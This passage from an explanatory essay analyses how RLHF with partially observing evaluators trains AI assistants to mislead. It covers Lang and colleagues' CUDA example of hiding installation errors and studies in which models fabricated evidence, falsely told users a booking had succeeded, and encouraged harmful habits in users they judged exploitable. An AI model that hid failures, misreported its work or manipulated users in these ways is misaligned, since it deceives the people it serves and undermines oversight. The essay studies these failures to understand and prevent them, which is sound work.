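If this model is right, the assistant can learn everything it needs from her choices. For example, if β is 1 and she picks s over s′ 73% of the time, she must value s 1 unit more than s′. With enough comparisons, the assistant can determine G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which behavior is best.

But the formula compares what actually happened, as if she had seen all of it. Someone using a chat assistant with tools sees its final message, but usually not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. RLHF therefore amounts to an assistance game with a wrong model of what the person observes.

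### An evaluator who sees only the log

In the main example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA on a computer, and the evaluator sees only a log. The assistant can install it normally, in which case any failure leaves an error message in the log. It can also install it with a setting that discards error messages, or skip the installation. A hidden failure and a skipped installation both leave the log empty, so the evaluator has to guess which one happened.

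Suppose that the installation works half the time. It is worth 6 to her if it works, −2 if it fails openly, −4 if it fails without her knowing, and 0 if the assistant skips it. When the log is empty, a trusting evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and a suspicious one thinks there is a 90% chance. With these invented numbers, the options compare as follows:

| What the assistant does | True value to her | How good it looks to a trusting evaluator | How good it looks to a suspicious evaluator |
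|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | −3.6 |

RLHF rewards whatever looks best to the evaluator, so it teaches the assistant to hide errors from a trusting one. In the example, a hidden failure is worth −4 to the evaluator, but she rates the empty log as if it were worth −0.4. Hiding errors stops being the better policy once she assigns a probability above 50% to a hidden failure when she sees an empty log. Lang and colleagues calculated the threshold for their own version and trained simulated agents on it. The agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the calculated threshold. By contrast, when an assistant is rewarded for the quality of the person's decision, as in the example from Emmons and colleagues, the best policy is to turn logging on.

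Suspicion can also lead the assistant to attempt an installation it should skip. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should skip it, because even an open attempt is worth −1.2 on average. But skipping leaves an empty log, which the suspicious evaluator still rates at −3.6 because she thinks an attempt may have failed in secret. RLHF therefore favors the open attempt, even though it will probably fail.

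Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the assistant looks better than the truly best policy would, and the evaluator overrates it more than she would overrate that policy. In overjustification, the assistant gives up real value so that she underrates it less. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

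They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best policies according to RLHF and the truly best policies are different, provided that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees. The reason is an identity:

how good a policy looks − how good it is = average overrating − average underrating.

The policy that RLHF favors looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which means that the favored policy has more overrating or less underrating than the best one.

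Both failures would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about what it might have hidden. Her ratings would then be right on average, even if she saw nothing. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Instead, the assistant learns through the trial and error of reinforcement learning how she reacts to an empty log, while the formula for interpreting her choices assumes that nothing was hidden. The same mismatch between prediction and interpretation made the holiday assistant's learning riggable.

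### Telling the learner what she cannot see

An obvious fix is to give the learner a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs. The formula then uses the reward she would expect after seeing the log instead of the actual reward of each record. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator on the CUDA task and on a second task, in which the assistant installs NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the assistant can also print a long report that the evaluator would rather not read.

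| Task | Chance that it works | What she believes when the log is empty | Standard RLHF | With her beliefs modeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% chance of a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% chance of a hidden failure | Installs openly | Skips it (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% chance of a successful installation | Skips it | Installs with the normal log (best) |
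| NumPy | 50% | 10% chance of a successful installation | Prints the long report | Installs with the normal log (best) |

The correct model led to the best policy in three cases out of four. It failed in the first case because a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. A learner can therefore infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices. In the earlier example, both were worth 6. If she thinks they are equally likely, her choices would fit equally well if success were worth 11 with errors hidden and 1 with errors shown. A learner that settled on 11 and 1 would value hiding errors at 3.5 and showing them at −0.5.

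More generally, no number of comparisons can distinguish two reward functions, apart from a constant, if the difference between them averages to zero under her beliefs for every log she might see. The CUDA task has this ambiguity in the second row too, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. The NumPy task has no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also describe a case in which a reward function that fits all the feedback leads to worse behavior than standard RLHF.

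Where there is no ambiguity, the model of the evaluator's beliefs doesn't have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues prove that if the model's error is small enough, the resulting error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality depends on the task and can be large. The designer also has to know what probability the evaluator would assign to every possible course of events after seeing each possible log.

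Nobody forms beliefs in that much detail, and Lang and Forré (2025) drop the requirement in a later paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that an evaluator thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid, simple or vulnerable to attack. Her rating is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she likes it.

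Suppose a rater values valid code at 4 and a vulnerability at −5. She gives a program 4 because she misses the vulnerability in it. A learner that assumes she saw the vulnerability concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter to her. A learner that knows she missed it avoids this mistake, but if she has never noticed a vulnerability in any program she rated, her ratings are consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. If she is then shown one valid program with a vulnerability she notices, she rates it −1, and the learner can work out the −5.

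More generally, the learner can recover the reward if it can build every real combination of features by adding and subtracting the combinations that the evaluator believed she saw. Lang and Forré also show that the learner's model of her beliefs needn't be the true one, but it must be able to represent every pairing of values and ratings that the true model allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a capable AI model and adapting a copy of that model to overlook what the evaluator would overlook. The proposal is entirely theoretical, and they call this adaptation its most speculative part. If the adapted copy noticed more than she does, the learner would again treat her oversights as preferences.

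*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) objects that methods of this kind need a known right answer or measurable beliefs, which limits their use in open-ended conversation. Beliefs do seem to be the right thing to measure when possible. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures of deception with people's ratings of how deceptive a conversation was. "Belief misalignment", or how far the listener's beliefs end up from the truth, matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

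### Models that learned to mislead

Two experiments from 2024 showed that language models learn to exploit what evaluators miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Then 35 evaluators judged whether the answers were correct, and 10 programming students judged the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

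The training reward imitated ordinary human judgment. For the questions, one version used a model of people's general preferences between chatbots, and another used a model of how people rated answers on this task. For the code, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
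|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After RLHF, they made up more convincing evidence for wrong answers and argued for those answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so they weren't getting lazy.

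Wen and colleagues also trained models by scoring them on whether their output was actually correct. These models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. Of the results in these experiments, this one best supports the first step of the no-deception argument, which is that an assistant scored on the real goal gains nothing from approval itself. But the researchers could score correctness automatically only because they had chosen tasks with known answers.

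Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied feedback from users rather than paid evaluators. They repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to make a booking, such as a flight, using a tool that always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

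In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use, and some of them rewarded it for encouraging those habits. When only 2% of users were "gameable", the model learned to identify them from their background information. It encouraged their habits and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change.

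Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. It could do this without saying anything false, and so avoid a request that would have exposed the error.

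The simulated users followed instructions that made them reward bad behavior, so the study doesn't measure how common such users are. It shows that an assistant trained for approval can use knowledge of individuals against them. Williams and colleagues note that paid evaluators are less exposed to this, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it. But an assistant in an assistance game is meant to learn as much as it can about the person it serves, and whether that knowledge is safe depends on the assistant's objective.

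*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also cites earlier research that found people rate answers higher when they match their own views. The withdrawal alone doesn't establish that ratings caused the flattery, so the controlled experiments remain the stronger evidence.

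### An assistant that is unsure what she wants

All of these models were rewarded for approval or an imitation of it, except those that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness. Nothing in the models' training gave them a reason to ask what the person really wanted. The results show that models learn to find and exploit gaps in what evaluators see, but not how an assistant would behave if it were uncertain about θ and treated approval only as evidence about it.

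A calculation suggests that such an assistant could still go wrong in a different way. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the CUDA user doesn't mind failed installations. A few installations fail, the log happens to show nothing, and she approves. If the assistant assumes that she sees everything, it concludes that she is approving of the failures. Suppose it considers such approval three times as likely from someone who doesn't mind failures as from someone who does. After five approvals, the probability rises from 1% to 71%. If the assistant knew that she saw only an empty log, it would consider her approval equally likely either way, and the probability would stay at 1%.

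This assistant may stop reporting failures because it has concluded that she doesn't care about them, even though it never wanted her approval or set out to mislead her. While it is still unsure, however, it expects to gain from asking her whether failures matter, and an honest question would correct the mistake. The trained models lacked this protection. None of these experiments tested whether the assistant would ask before reaching the wrong conclusion.

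### Judging after the outcome

Approval could also become a better guide to what people want if evaluators gave it later. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator rates advice before she knows how it will turn out, so her rating depends on a prediction that the advice itself can distort. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which uses a language model to simulate what she does after getting the advice and what results. She rates the advice after seeing this simulated outcome.

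They tested it with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant which of three products has it. She scores −1 if she buys one without the feature and 0 if she buys nothing. If she buys one with the feature, her score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In training, a language model stood in for the customer. One assistant trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average result fell to −0.71. Training on ratings given with simulated hindsight lowered the average rating to 0.41 and raised the average result to 0.18. The result was still 0.12 when the small assistant model simulated the outcomes itself, less accurately.

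Liang and colleagues then ran a study in which 200 people each questioned one of two trained assistants. Participants chose their questions from a short menu and received answers written in advance. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
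| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two assistants apart until they saw the outcome, but then the difference was large. This difference was measured with real people, although the training used none. The hindsight assistant also did better on general tests of truthfulness, despite being trained only on shopping.

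The method relies less on the evaluator's foresight and more on the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to distort it, because the simulation can determine whether a product is suitable without using what the assistant said. The assistant then can't improve the simulated outcome through what it says about a product, but training can still favor advice that works only in the simulation. If simulated laptops never break down, for example, training won't penalize a model for recommending unreliable ones.

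The evaluator also has to see the outcome and recognize it as bad. A missing feature on a television is easy to recognize, but a vulnerability in a program may go unnoticed for years. The theoretical guarantee assumes a Boltzmann-rational evaluator who sees far enough ahead. What she misses after N steps can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 0.05 after fifty steps. A lie can still be rewarded if its consequences come after the simulation ends.

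Some lies leave the user with no outcome by which to judge the advice. In the user study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If training works the same way, an assistant could falsely say that no product is suitable, and the customer would never find out what she had missed. The lies of the booking assistant that talked people out of their trips could go undetected for the same reason.

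Hindsight also makes the person's later judgment the standard, which is a problem if the assistant has changed that judgment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would thank the system after seeing the outcome.
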